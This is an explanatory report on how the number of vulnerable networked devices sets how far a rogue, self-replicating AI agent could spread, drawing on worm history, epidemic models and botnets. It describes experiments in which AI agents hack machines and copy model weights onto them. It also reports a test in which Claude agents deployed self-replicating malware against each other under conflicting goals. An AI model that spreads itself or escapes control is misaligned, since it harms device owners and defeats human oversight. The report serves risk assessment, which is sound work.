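# How the density of vulnerable networked devices shapes the risk of a rogue AI spreading

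## What would it mean for a rogue AI to spread from device to device?

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without human help. Worms have spread across the internet since 1988, and the larger ones took over thousands or even hundreds of thousands of computers within hours or days. AI researchers now ask whether an AI agent could spread in the same way, by breaking into a machine, starting a working copy of itself there and repeating the process from both machines. The main concern is a rogue AI, meaning an AI agent that no person or organisation controls. Such an agent needs hardware to run on, and one way to get it is to take over other people's devices.

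Worms get in through vulnerabilities, which are software flaws or careless settings, such as an easily guessed password, that let an outsider take control of a machine. A software flaw can be fixed with a patch, a small change to the program, but the patch protects only the machines whose owners install it. Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in its database software before the flaw became public in July 2002. Half a year later, a worm called Slammer used that flaw to infect at least 75,000 machines, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003).

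Slammer's copies only searched for more machines to infect. A botnet is a set of hijacked devices that someone can use together, such as fifty thousand home cameras controlled by one operator, even if each camera is of little use on its own. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, warned that anyone who controlled a large number of machines could flood targets with traffic, or steal and corrupt large amounts of information.

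A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, often many gigabytes in size. Anyone can download the weights of an "open-weight" model such as Alibaba's Qwen, while companies like OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models on their own servers. Weights do nothing by themselves. Ordinary software called a harness passes instructions to the model, runs the commands the model writes and feeds back the results. The model and harness together make an agent. An agent asked to repair a slow website, for example, reads the logs, tries a fix, checks whether the site got faster and tries something else if it did not. Copying an agent onto a new machine requires moving the weights, the harness and the written instructions, then getting them all running.

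### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, the internet connected about 60,000 computers, most of them at universities and research laboratories. At about five o'clock Eastern time, someone started a worm on one of them. Spafford (1991) reports in *The Internet Worm Incident* that staff at Stanford found the worm at nine, and that by midnight it had reached Berkeley, Princeton, MIT and an army laboratory. It got in through several routes, including flaws in two common utility programs, weak passwords, and trusted connections between neighbouring machines.

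The worm destroyed no files. People noticed it because copies kept arriving at machines that already had one, until some machines could do nothing else. The design included a check for other copies, but one copy in seven skipped it. The alleged author, Robert T. Morris, apparently could not call the program back. He phoned someone at Harvard, who posted an anonymous warning at 3:34 in the morning with brief instructions for stopping the worm, but the overloaded network delayed the message for more than a day.

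Berkeley released a first patch before six that morning. In the afternoon, Purdue found that the worm was reinfecting patched machines through a different flaw. By Friday evening, two days after the start, most sites were clean. But a review by the US Congress's audit office, GAO (1989), found that more than a month later several vendors had reportedly still not supplied fixes.

Nobody knows how many machines the Morris worm infected. The usual figure is 6,000, which GAO traced to an estimate that a tenth of the machines at MIT were infected. Somebody then applied that proportion to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly arrived at 1,000 to 3,000, so the two estimates differ by up to a factor of six. The common claim that the worm took down a tenth of the internet also comes from the MIT estimate.

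### What an AI agent would change

A classic worm is short and always attacks in the same way. Slammer was 376 bytes long, about as many characters as three or four sentences of English. Two other worms of the period, Code Red and Nimda, were about 4 and 60 kilobytes. Slammer fitted into a single packet of data, which each copy sent to one random address after another without waiting for a reply. If the machine at that address ran a database with the flaw Slammer exploited, it was infected. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and within ten minutes the worm had infected more than 90 percent of all vulnerable machines.

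An AI agent plans its attack after encountering a machine. For *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a prototype at the University of Toronto that examines each machine, chooses a weakness, tries to exploit it and revises its plan if the attempt fails. They ran it in a sealed network of Linux, Windows and smart-home-type devices, where it took about five days to reach half of the devices because each target required hundreds of calls to the model.

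The size of a model's weights also slows its spread. In May 2026, the safety group Palisade Research had agents copy a model from machine to machine, and its weights came to about 119 gigabytes, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Sending a file that size takes more than two and a half hours at 100 megabits per second, a good connection for a server in 2003. The Slammer worm, released that year, could send over 30,000 copies of itself per second over the same connection. A modern connection ten times as fast still needs about a quarter of an hour to send the weights.

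Security specialists who spoke to Live Science expected transfers like that to stand out on a monitored company network. They are probably right, but few households monitor their own traffic. Slammer was also easy to notice, since its scanning jammed whole networks, yet it had infected nearly every vulnerable machine long before the first operators began to block it. Being visible hinders a worm only if people have time to act, and a worm that needs days to spread gives them that time. However, Guan and colleagues deliberately left any means of concealment out of their prototype, so the ease of spotting it is weak evidence of how easily people would spot a worm designed to hide. They also expect the prototype's five-day window to narrow as hardware and models get faster.

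Slammer could run on any machine that had the flawed database. An agent that carries its own model needs a machine with enough memory and processing power to run it, which at present usually means one with a graphics processor (GPU). Most devices on the internet aren't powerful enough. The Toronto prototype got round this by running the model only on captured machines with a GPU, while lightweight agents on laptops or cameras sent their questions there. A camera in this arrangement is a thin device, which is too weak to run the model but still useful as a foothold for the next break-in.

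Smaller models are the other way around the problem. In October 2026, Anthropic warned that small models may be months away from copying themselves onto smart ovens and off-brand TV boxes (ABC News, *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices*, 2026). The company expected these models to spread slowly but be hard to shut down, since they would have no central point to switch off.

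### Sparse for one spreader, dense for another

Vulnerable density is the share of reachable addresses or devices that a given spreader can break into. It depends on the spreader as well as the network, so the same network can have different densities for different spreaders.

The Morris worm could run only on Sun 3 and VAX computers with a particular family of the Unix operating system. Spafford records that all 210 of its attempts over twelve hours at the University of Pennsylvania failed because none of the machines it attacked was susceptible. At the research institute SRI, staff shut down more than 120 machines in one centre the next day and found the worm on between a third and a half of them. The share of machines the worm could infect that night was therefore zero among those it attacked at Pennsylvania and at least a third in the SRI centre.

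The way a spreader looks for targets changes the figure as well. The Morris worm read lists of other machines that its host already knew about, so there was usually a real computer behind the addresses it tried. Measured against the 60,000 computers then online, it infected somewhere between 2 and 10 percent. Slammer guessed among roughly 4.3 billion possible addresses, many of them empty, and its 75,000 victims work out at one address in 57,000. Code Red, which had used a different flaw eighteen months earlier, infected 359,000 machines, or about one address in 12,000. (Counts of infected machines are a floor, because some vulnerable ones always escape.)

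For an agent that can use many attacks, the densities of devices vulnerable to each one add up. Suppose that in a network of 1,000 devices, 20 have flaw A, 50 have flaw B, and 100 share a password with a neighbour, with no overlap between the groups. For a classic worm built for flaw A, the density is 2 percent, and the worm can no longer spread once the owners patch all 20 machines. For an agent that can use any of the three weaknesses, the density is 17 percent, and the same patching only lowers it to 15 percent. This happened on a small scale in 1988, when the Morris worm reinfected patched machines at Purdue.

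But suppose only ten of those 170 vulnerable devices have the hardware to run the model. The network is then fairly dense in devices where the AI could gain a foothold, but only 1 percent of its devices could host a full copy. For a classic worm, these two densities were normally the same, because a program of a few kilobytes could run on nearly any device it could break into.

### Whether it can, whether it would, and how far it would get

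News coverage tends to merge questions that need different evidence. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026), reporting on the Palisade study, repeated the researchers' warning that switching off one infected computer would no longer be enough if working copies existed elsewhere. That is true, but the study did not measure how many copies would exist elsewhere or for how long.

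Palisade tested whether an AI agent can copy itself when someone orders it to, on machines that the researchers had made easy to break into. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that the best model succeeded in up to 81 percent of attempts. Models such as Claude and GPT have no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen rather than of themselves, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains.

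Whether an AI would try to spread without orders is a question of propensity, which calls for different evidence than capability does. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports that Claude agents used self-replicating malware against one another in a test with conflicting goals. That result makes the possibility harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show how likely it is.

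The rest of this report is about reach, meaning how far a spreading agent would get. Reach depends on the agent's capability, but also on many things that no test of a model can reveal: how many devices have holes the agent can use, how soon their owners patch them, how different the devices are from one another, and how quickly somebody cleans an infected machine. For example, even a fully capable and determined agent would fail to spread on the network at Pennsylvania if it had only the Morris worm's attacks.

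An outbreak's early growth would look much the same whether a criminal released the agent on purpose or it escaped from its developer, because the agent would enter the same network, with the same holes and the same patches. The main difference is that a human backer can rent servers or restart the agent after defenders have wiped it out, so a supported outbreak should last at least as long as an abandoned one. Several of the specialists in Live Science think criminals are the more immediate danger.

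### From tapeworms to "autonomous replication and adaptation"

The idea is older than the internet. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could reproduce itself. The name "worm" goes back to John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), in which programs called tapeworms live inside computers and spread to others. Researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto then built real worms, which moved between machines to do useful work without breaking into any of them. These worms spread to get computing done, and in that respect they resemble a rogue AI more than the Morris worm does.

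The AI version took its present form in 2023, when *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment et al., 2023) introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for an agent's ability to acquire resources, create copies of itself and adapt to new challenges in the wild. The term applies whether the agent escapes or someone releases it deliberately, and it refers only to ability, not inclination. The agents tested that year completed only the easiest of the twelve tasks. In a companion proposal, *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, a researcher from the same organisation, ARC Evals, tried to determine which tasks an agent would have to pass before people should worry.

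The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland et al.) uses 201 tasks to test separately four abilities an AI would need to spread: getting resources, copying model weights out of their owner's control, setting up copies on new hardware, and staying there afterwards. Hijacking devices is only one way to do this. An agent with money could rent computers instead, and the density of vulnerable devices would then matter much less to it.

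### Why old outbreaks count as evidence

Past worms are the only full-scale record of self-spreading software on networks whose owners had not agreed to a test. The AI experiments took place in small networks that researchers had filled with vulnerabilities, and Guan and colleagues describe their own network, which had no internal barriers, as a worst case. Such experiments help us understand the AI that is spreading, but the worm record is a much better guide to the devices and the people who patch and clean them, because any intruder, however clever, has to reach a vulnerable machine before its owner patches it.

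The analogy with worms is weakest where it assumes that the attack stays fixed. Once owners start patching against a classic worm, the pool of vulnerable machines only shrinks. The Toronto prototype could exploit newly published flaws within hours of disclosure, so its pool could grow during an outbreak. An agent could also decide to stop spreading. Moore and colleagues pointed out in 2003 that a more sophisticated worm might infect everything it could and then go silent, and that defenders might never identify many of the infected machines. Most counts of past outbreaks rely on worms that kept producing detectable traffic.

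Slow hops and the need for capable hosts, by contrast, would tend to make a rogue AI spread less easily than Slammer did. Since these differences don't obviously cancel out, nobody can forecast its spread by scaling an old outbreak up or down. The narrower measurements from past outbreaks carry over best: how growth varied with density, how fast owners patched, and how long infected machines stayed infected.

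## How does the number of vulnerable devices set the speed of an outbreak?

Code Red and Slammer both guessed internet addresses at random, and nearly every guess failed. How fast such a worm spreads depends on how many guesses each copy makes per second and on the vulnerable density, which is the share of guesses that succeed.

### The random-scanning model

IPv4, the older version of the internet's addressing system, writes each address as 32 binary digits, which allows for 2³² or about 4.3 billion addresses. Suppose N of them lead to machines that the worm can infect. A random guess then finds one with probability N/2³². If each infected machine makes s guesses, or probes, per second, it finds on average

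K = sN / 2³²

vulnerable machines per second. K is the growth rate. It rises in proportion to N, so with twice as many vulnerable machines, each copy finds victims twice as fast. It also rises in proportion to s, so a worm that probes ten times as fast grows just as quickly on a tenth of the density.

While few machines have the worm, almost every hit is a new infection. The number of infected machines then grows like money at compound interest, and it doubles every

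ln 2 / K ≈ 0.69 / K.

This is shorter than 1/K, the average time one copy needs to find one victim, because each new copy starts searching straight away.

Later, more and more hits land on machines that already have the worm. If a is the infected share of the vulnerable machines, only the fraction 1 − a of hits still counts, and

da/dt = K a (1 − a).

Staniford and colleagues derived this equation for Code Red. Epidemiologists know it as the logistic equation. Its solution,

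a(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−K(t − T))),

is an S-shaped curve that starts slowly, climbs steeply and flattens out as the worm runs short of new victims. T is the moment when half of the vulnerable machines have the worm. The curve is steepest at that point, with KN/4 new infections per unit of time.

Starting from one machine, a worm takes a time of about ln(N)/K to infect half of the vulnerable population, where N is the number of vulnerable machines and K is the worm's initial growth rate. The logarithm grows slowly, from 9.4 for 12,000 machines to 12.8 for 359,000. But K is proportional to N, so doubling the number of vulnerable machines halves the time each doubling of infections takes and adds only one more doubling. Staniford and colleagues' remark that the speed depends only on K and "not at all on the number of machines" is therefore true only for a fixed K.

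The model also assumes that the copies guess addresses independently, and the Code Red worm shows how much this matters. In its first version, from July 2001, every copy's random number generator started from the same value. All the copies therefore worked through the same list of addresses, and new copies mostly repeated probes that older ones had already made. The number of infected machines grew linearly and never became large. A week later, a version without that mistake began to spread among the same vulnerable web servers.

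### Code Red: six guesses a second

Moore, Shannon and Brown, in *Code-Red* (2002), counted more than 359,000 infected addresses in under 14 hours on 19 July. They watched a block of unused addresses that made up 1/256 of the IPv4 internet, where any probe was suspicious. Their data fit a growth rate of 1.6 per hour, a doubling time of 26 minutes. Staniford and colleagues used the probes arriving at a single organisation and got 1.8 per hour, a doubling time of 23 minutes.

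The model also predicts the peak infection rate well, although nobody fitted it to that number. It predicts a peak of between 2,400 and 2,700 new infections per minute. Moore and colleagues measured just over 2,000, with a gap in their data near the peak.

An outbreak like this stays small for most of its duration. At a growth rate of 1.8 per hour, a worm that starts on one machine takes about five hours to infect the first 10,000 machines, which is less than 3 percent of the total. It then takes about three more hours to reach 90 percent.

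Rearranging the formula gives the scan rate: s = K × 2³² / N. For Code Red, this is between 5.3 and 6 probes per second from each machine. Moore and colleagues observed roughly 11, about twice as many. Part of the gap may come from repeated requests, since a computer that gets no answer usually tries again and so sends several packets to one address. Another likely cause is that many of the infected computers were home and office machines that people switched off at night. Fewer than 359,000 were therefore online at any one time, and a smaller N requires a larger s to produce the same growth. Chen and Ji (2008), in *An Information-Theoretical View of Network-Aware Malware Attacks*, use 358 probes per minute, or six per second. The formula gives exactly this figure for 360,000 machines and a growth rate of 1.8, so it is probably the same calculation and not a separate measurement.

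Code Red stopped spreading at midnight by design and started again on 1 August, after owners had patched many of the servers. The August outbreak is the closest thing on record to an experiment on density, because the code was the same but fewer machines were vulnerable. The growth rate fell to about 0.7 per hour. If s had not changed, N must have dropped to around 39 percent of its July value, or 140,000 machines.

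Moore and colleagues counted 275,000 infected addresses on the first day of August's outbreak, 77 percent of July's figure. Such counts overstate the number of infected computers, because many internet providers give a computer a new address each time it connects. Over two weeks in August, the researchers recorded two million infected addresses, but never more than 143,000 active in any ten minutes. That is very close to the formula's 140,000. The agreement is partly luck, because the formula's estimate was based on July's figure, which was also a count of addresses. August's slower growth fits a smaller vulnerable population, but we can't use it to work out precisely how much smaller.

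### Slammer: a thinner population and a much faster scanner

Slammer's vulnerable machines were about a fifth as dense as Code Red's, but the worm grew more than 200 times as fast. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) attributes the difference to how the two worms searched for victims. Code Red ran 99 searches in parallel on each machine, and each search had to get a reply or time out before trying another address. A machine probed six addresses per second in total, so each search spent about 16 seconds per address. Slammer's copies never waited for replies, so only the capacity of the victim's internet connection limited them. They averaged about 4,000 probes per second early on, and the fastest observed sent 26,000.

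Slammer's published growth rate, K, is 7 per minute, give or take 1. The doubling time is 0.69/K, so the infected population should have doubled about every 6 seconds. Moore and colleagues reported 8.5 seconds, which is 1/K, the time in which the population grows by a factor of 2.7. Their 37-minute doubling time for Code Red is also 1/K, for a rate of 1.6 per hour. They seem to have left out the factor of 0.69 both times.

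The measured scan rate doesn't settle whether the number of infected machines doubled every six seconds or every 8.5. With 75,000 vulnerable machines, doubling every six seconds (a growth rate of 7 per minute) would require each copy to send 6,700 probes per second, well above the measured 4,000. Doubling every 8.5 seconds would require 4,700. But 75,000 is a minimum, and with 100,000 vulnerable machines the higher growth rate would require only 5,000 probes per second. A range of six to nine seconds for the doubling time includes all of these possibilities.

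Slammer is also the clearest case of the model breaking down. After about three minutes, the worm's own traffic had filled the networks, and its total output levelled off at 55 million probes per second. That was about 730 per second for each of the 75,000 machines, less than a fifth of the early average. Extra copies no longer increased the total, so growth stopped being exponential.

This slowed Slammer but protected few machines. At 55 million random probes per second, each remaining vulnerable machine had a 1.3 percent chance of infection every second, so the number still uninfected halved about every 54 seconds. That fits the finding that the worm had infected more than 90 percent of its victims within ten minutes.

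### The reproduction number

Owners clean infected machines, disconnect them or switch them off, but in the model so far an infected machine stays infected for ever. *Worm Epidemics in Wireless Adhoc Networks* (2007) uses a common extension in which every machine is vulnerable, infected or immune, and infected machines become immune at a fixed removal rate, here called c. If owners remove a tenth of the infected machines per hour, c is 0.1 per hour and an infection lasts ten hours on average.

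Early in an outbreak, a copy finds K victims per hour for an average of 1/c hours. The number of machines it infects before its removal is therefore

R = K / c = (s / c) × (N / 2³²).

The reproduction number R is the number of probes one infected machine sends in its lifetime, s/c, multiplied by the density of vulnerable addresses. The outbreak grows when R is above one, because each copy more than replaces itself, and dies out when R is below one. If each copy of a worm sends a million probes, more than one address in a million must be vulnerable for the worm to keep spreading.

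At Code Red's growth rate of 1.8 per hour, owners would have had to remove infected machines within 33 minutes on average to push R below one. For Slammer, the average would have had to be less than nine seconds.

Density also affects how far the outbreak gets in the end. Suppose that removed machines stay immune and nobody patches a machine before it catches the worm. The share z of vulnerable machines that ever become infected then satisfies

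z = 1 − e^(−Rz).

If R, the average number of machines each infected machine infects early in an outbreak, is 4, the worm eventually reaches 98 percent of vulnerable machines. With R at 2 it reaches 80 percent, and with R at 1.1 only 18 percent. In a population of a million vulnerable machines, a worm with an R of 4 infects 980,000. Halving the vulnerable population lowers R to 2 and the total infected to about 400,000. Halving it again lowers R to 1, and the outbreak cannot take off. But when R is far above 1, removing half of the vulnerable machines only halves the damage, because the worm still reaches nearly all the rest.

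### Witty: 12,000 machines among 4.3 billion addresses

Before the Slammer worm, attackers regarded programs with 20,000 or fewer installations on the internet as poor targets for a scanning worm. Moore and colleagues argued in 2003 that a worm that scanned as fast as Slammer could infect a population of that size in under an hour. In March 2004, a worm called Witty infected an even smaller population in under an hour.

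The Witty worm exploited a flaw in Internet Security Systems' firewall software one day after the flaw became public. CAIDA, an internet measurement group in San Diego, estimated that about 12,000 computers were vulnerable, or one in every 358,000 internet addresses. That was a thirtieth of the density of computers vulnerable to Code Red, yet Witty infected most of them in about 45 minutes.

Like Slammer, the Witty worm sent packets as fast as each connection allowed. Each infected machine averaged 357 packets per second over the whole outbreak and 970 at its peak. With 12,000 vulnerable machines, those speeds give growth rates of 3.6 and 9.8 per hour. CAIDA saw 110 infected machines within the first ten seconds. Starting from that number, the worm in the model reaches 90 percent of the vulnerable machines in 42 minutes at the higher speed and almost two hours at the lower one, so the peak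 speed fits the observed outbreak much better.

| | Code Red (2001) | Slammer (2003) | Witty (2004) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable machines | about 359,000 | at least 75,000 | about 12,000 |
| Vulnerable density | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 57,000 | 1 in 358,000 |
| Probes per second per machine, measured | about 11 | about 4,000 | 357 to 970 |
| Probes per second per machine, from the fitted growth rate | 5 to 6 | about 6,700 | no fitted rate |
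| Growth rate | 1.6 to 1.8 per hour | 7 per minute | 3.6 to 9.8 per hour, calculated |
| Doubling time (0.69/K) | 23 to 26 minutes | about 6 seconds | 4 to 12 minutes, calculated |

Low density would have protected these machines against a slower worm. Twelve hours after the start, half of Witty's hosts had stopped sending probes, partly because owners and network operators reacted and partly because the worm gradually overwrote its victims' disks. If hosts dropped out at a constant rate, that rate was 0.058 per hour. A worm with Code Red's six probes per second would have grown at 0.060 per hour in this population before removals. Its R would have been 1.04, and it would have infected perhaps 8 percent of the machines over several weeks, if it had not died out early. Witty's R was between about 60 and 170.

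The same calculation puts Witty's threshold between 70 and 190 vulnerable machines on the entire IPv4 internet. The estimate is rough because a machine that only changed its address also seemed to go quiet, making removal look faster than it was. Correcting for that would lower the threshold. Almost any program that strangers can reach over the internet has enough users to exceed the threshold for a scanner this fast.

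### Why a head start matters less than density

A single copy of the Witty worm could not have infected 110 machines in ten seconds, so CAIDA concluded that whoever released it had used a prepared list of targets or machines already under their control. *Errata Security's The (wrong) theory (2014)* disputes this. Most of the early victims were in one US Army base's address block, and some had addresses that the worm's faulty random number generator could never produce.

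Starting with v machines instead of one saves the time the worm would have taken to reach v, which is ln(v)/K. For Witty at its peak speed, starting with 110 machines saved 29 minutes out of 71. *Limiting Self-Propagating Malware Based on Connection Failure Behavior through Hyper-Compact Estimators* (2016) also includes the number of starting machines in the logistic model, and finds that the time to infect any given share of the vulnerable machines is inversely proportional to the scan rate. Density has the same effect on that time, because K is proportional to both density and scan rate.

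Starting from one machine, the Code Red worm took a little over eight hours to infect 90 percent of the vulnerable machines. Starting from ten would have cut that by 77 minutes, to about seven hours, and left the final number of infections practically unchanged. If there had been ten times as many vulnerable machines, the worm would have reached 90 percent of them in under an hour and infected ten times as many in total.

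Starting numbers matter more close to the threshold. With an R of 2, an outbreak that begins on a single machine has an even chance of dying out, because someone may clean the first few machines before they infect others. With ten starting machines, that chance falls to about one in a thousand. Below the threshold, the total number of infections is proportional to the number of starting machines. At an R of 0.9, each starting machine leads to an average of ten infections, itself included, before the chain ends. Somebody who keeps releasing new copies could therefore hold a fair number of machines without causing an epidemic.

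### Address translation and IPv6

N counts only the vulnerable machines that an outsider can reach over the internet, which may be a small fraction of all those with the flaw. Most homes have one public IPv4 address, which the router shares among the phones, televisions and printers inside through network address translation (NAT). As a side effect, the router drops unsolicited incoming connections unless the owner has set up an exception. A worm that guesses IPv4 addresses therefore reaches the router but not the devices behind it.

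Machines behind a firewall lose its protection once a worm gets in by another route. Nimda, which spread in September 2001 by email as well as by scanning, infected many machines behind company firewalls. Even Code Red was found at 390 addresses from a range reserved for private networks, and Moore and colleagues suspected that it had infected many more such machines that they could not observe.

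IPv6, the newer addressing system, has 2¹²⁸ addresses, far too many to guess at random. Even with a billion vulnerable devices, one infected machine sending 4,000 probes per second would need more than two billion billion years to find its first victim. But IPv6 also gives every device in a home its own public address, so routers no longer need NAT. Unless the router has a firewall and it is turned on, devices such as printers are exposed to the internet.

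Rye, Levin and Beverly (2025) found in *Where Have All the Firewalls Gone?* that the large number of IPv6 addresses does not reliably protect these devices. By probing only addresses likely to be in use, they got answers from 14.9 million addresses inside home networks, or one for every 1,600 probes. They reached 45,129 HP printers, eleven times as many as they could find in all of IPv4 through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Only three printers appeared in both sets. About half of Google's users now connect over IPv6.

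Answering a probe doesn't make a device vulnerable, though, and many of the 14.9 million addresses that answered were not separate devices. Where the researchers could compare distances, about two thirds of the inside addresses seemed to belong to the router. They found just over 10,000 devices with outdated remote-login software that had known serious flaws. That is about one per 2.4 million probes, a seventh of the density of devices vulnerable to Witty. So vulnerable devices are sparse in IPv6 homes, but a spreader that knows where to look can now reach them. The count of vulnerable devices is a minimum, since the researchers deliberately left out many addresses that an attacker would try.

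### Clusters and target lists

Vulnerable machines sit close together on the internet because an organisation tends to run the same software on many neighbouring machines. The formula doesn't account for this clustering, since it uses the average density of the whole internet. Code Red II, an unrelated worm that exploited the same flaw as Code Red, took advantage of the clustering by sending most of its probes to addresses near its own.

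Chen and Ji measure the effect with what they call the non-uniformity factor. Divide the address space into M equal blocks, let pᵢ be the share of vulnerable machines in block i, and calculate

β = M × (p₁² + p₂² + … ).

β is 1 if the vulnerable machines are spread evenly across the M blocks, and M if they all sit in one block. With four blocks that hold 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent of the machines, β is about 2.1. A worm that directs a fraction p of its probes at its own block, and the rest at random, initially grows at a rate of K(1 − p + pβ), compared with K for a worm that sends all its probes at random.

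They divided the internet into 65,536 blocks and calculated β for five sets of addresses, getting values from 31 to 127, with the highest for Witty's victims. Three of the sets listed sources of suspicious traffic, which are only a stand-in for vulnerable machines. In their simulation of a worm with Code Red's speed and population, random scanning took ten hours to reach 99 percent of the machines, while scanning nearby addresses first took about one hour. That is a smaller gain than β suggests, presumably because the advantage shrinks as more of each cluster is infected.

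Chen and Ji also argued in 2008 that clustering could make up for the size of the IPv6 address space. Their example gives a growth rate about four times Code Red's, but that number means little because it assumes a hundred million vulnerable machines in a single subnetwork. The measurements by Rye and colleagues are much better evidence that the size of IPv6 can't be relied on for protection.

Attackers can also do the searching beforehand. Staniford and colleagues simulated a worm that sent 100 probes per second and infected nearly all of 300,000 vulnerable machines in just under an hour. Starting with a list of 10,000 likely targets and dividing up the search better cut this to about 15 minutes. They estimated that a small worm with a complete list of the world's web servers could infect almost all the vulnerable ones in under 30 seconds. About a quarter of the servers in their example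 had the flaw, so about one probe in four would reach a vulnerable machine, compared with one in many thousands in a random search.

For worms of a few kilobytes, finding victims took up nearly all the time, and the model treats the break-in itself as instant. An AI agent that carries its own weights has a long hop time as well. If it deals with one target at a time, its growth rate becomes

K = 1 / (search time + hop time),

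where the search time is 2³²/(sN). At Code Red's density and Slammer's scan rate, a search takes about three seconds. Sending the weights from Palisade's experiment takes about a quarter of an hour, even over a fast connection. Doubling the density would then save a second and a half per infection. For an agent like that, density would have little effect on the early speed, but it would still determine how many machines the agent could reach in total.

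## How many vulnerable devices are there, and what have botnets made of them?

The worms of 2001 to 2004 infected servers and office computers. Many big botnets since 2016 have consisted of cheaper devices, such as cameras, video recorders, home routers and television boxes. Nobody keeps a register of which of these devices are vulnerable, so most estimates are inferred from the number that botnets have taken over.

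### Mirai: 62 factory logins

The Mirai botnet appeared in August 2016, and within weeks its operators were using it to knock well-known websites offline by flooding them with traffic. Mirai got into devices by trying factory-set user names and passwords, which many owners had never changed. When a copy found a device that offered a remote login, it tried ten pairs chosen at random from a list of only 62.

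In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues followed the outbreak from July 2016 to February 2017. They mainly watched a network telescope, a block of 4.7 million unused addresses like the one Moore and colleagues had used for Code Red. Mirai's probes were easy to recognise because a normally random number in each packet always matched the packet's destination address. Chance would have produced about 86 such packets in the dataset, but the researchers recorded 116 billion. They also used regular internet-wide scans to identify the infected devices, decoys to collect copies of the program, domain name records to trace its control servers, and logs from the companies it attacked.

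The outbreak began with a single address, which scanned the internet for about two hours. Forty minutes later, 834 devices started scanning within one minute. The number reached 11,000 after ten minutes and 64,500 after 20 hours.

Antonakakis and colleagues give an initial doubling time of 75 minutes. This seems to be an average over the whole 20 hours, since one device doubling every 75 minutes becomes 65,536 devices in exactly that time. But Mirai gained its first 11,000 devices in ten minutes, presumably because its operators had collected working logins during the two-hour scan and then used them all at once. After that, the number of infected devices doubled about every eight hours.

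Most of the hijacked devices scanned slowly, sending less than 250 bytes of probes per second, or roughly five probes. Slammer sent about 6,000 times as much data. With 250,000 vulnerable devices and five probes per second, the number of infections would double every 40 minutes if every hit led to an infection. But a copy that tried ten of 62 logins had about a one in six chance of trying the right one, which stretches the doubling time to around four hours. Restarts wiped Mirai from a device, which may explain part of the remaining gap. The researchers also suspect that the separate server that installed the program on each victim was a bottleneck.

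Mirai levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September. It briefly reached 600,000 at the end of November, after one variant began to exploit a flaw in home routers. Many of the new victims were customers of European internet providers, and most of those had disappeared from the botnet by 10 December, after prompt patching. Mirai could therefore probably reach around 300,000 devices with factory passwords alone, or one IPv4 address in 14,000, which is close to the density of servers vulnerable to Code Red.

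The researchers could identify the type or maker behind only 31.5 percent of the responses they collected. Most of the devices they identified were security cameras, video recorders and home routers, many from a few large manufacturers such as Dahua, Huawei and ZTE. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam together had 41.5 percent of the infections.

Before the outbreak, China had 22.5 percent of the world's devices that offered this kind of remote login, but it had only 6.5 percent of the infections. Colombia had 1.7 percent of the devices and 14 percent of the infections. A count of open logins would have been a poor guide to which countries were most at risk, because the risk depended on how many of those devices still had a password on Mirai's list.

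### Hajime: new weaknesses, new devices

Hajime, a botnet from the same period, targeted many of the same devices but was never used to attack anyone, and its operator claimed to be securing the devices. It has no central control server, and its copies pass updates to one another through the public network that BitTorrent users use to share files. Herwig, Harvey and colleagues, in *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*, joined that network and listed the copies every 16 minutes from January to May 2018. Hajime's operator published separate versions for five types of processor, so the version a copy requested showed what kind of device it was running on.

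The botnet stayed at about 40,000 active copies until 24 March, when the operator added an attack on a flaw in MikroTik routers. Most copies fetched the update at midnight. An average of 42,674 copies were active in the hour before midnight. An hour later the average was 71,026, and a day after that it reached 93,467.

An internet-wide scan identified 0.8 percent of Hajime's devices as MikroTik routers before the update and 80 percent the day after. The true share after the update was probably lower, since the new arrivals made up only about half of the botnet. The scan may have overstated it because MikroTik routers answer scans more often than other hijacked devices. The update added these routers to Hajime's pool, although their number on the internet had stayed the same.

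Russia had about 500 of the bots before the update, 3,699 within five hours of it, and almost 6,000 five hours after that. South Korea, Turkey and Mexico saw practically no change. In May the operator added an attack on a type of fibre-optic home router, and most of the new devices were in Mexico, which rose from ninth to third among the affected countries. The effects varied this much because people in different countries own different kinds of devices. Nearly all of Hajime's devices in China used one type of processor, for example, while most of those in the United States used another.

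In both cases the new pool filled up within about a day, so a count of vulnerable devices can go out of date quickly.

### Kimwolf and Aisuru

The largest recent botnets are made up of off-brand television boxes, cheap streaming devices that run a free version of Android without Google's security protections. Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets* estimates that the Kimwolf botnet had more than two million devices by the end of 2025, most of them such boxes.

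Kimwolf reached them through residential proxies, services that rent out household internet connections to strangers who want to hide where their traffic comes from. Many of the boxes leave the factory with software that enrols them in such a service. Several proxy companies also let customers reach the home's local network, where Kimwolf's operators found boxes that accepted commands without a password. The home router offered no protection because the connection came from inside the network.

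Synthient found that 67 percent of the Android devices in the network of one proxy company, IPIDEA, accepted commands in this way, and it counted about six million vulnerable addresses. Kimwolf usually found a new device within minutes of it joining the network. A worm guessing internet addresses, without access to the network, would have reached almost none of the vulnerable devices. IPIDEA closed the hole on 28 December 2025.

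Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, reports that two-thirds of Kimwolf's infections are unprotected television boxes. Synthient's own report applies that figure to all Android devices in IPIDEA's network, infected or not, so it is weak evidence of which devices make up Kimwolf. The lists of infected models from Synthient and XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* are better evidence, and television boxes lead both. The two sources differ on geography. Synthient names Vietnam first among the countries with many infections, but XLab's top 15, led by Brazil, India and the United States, doesn't include it.

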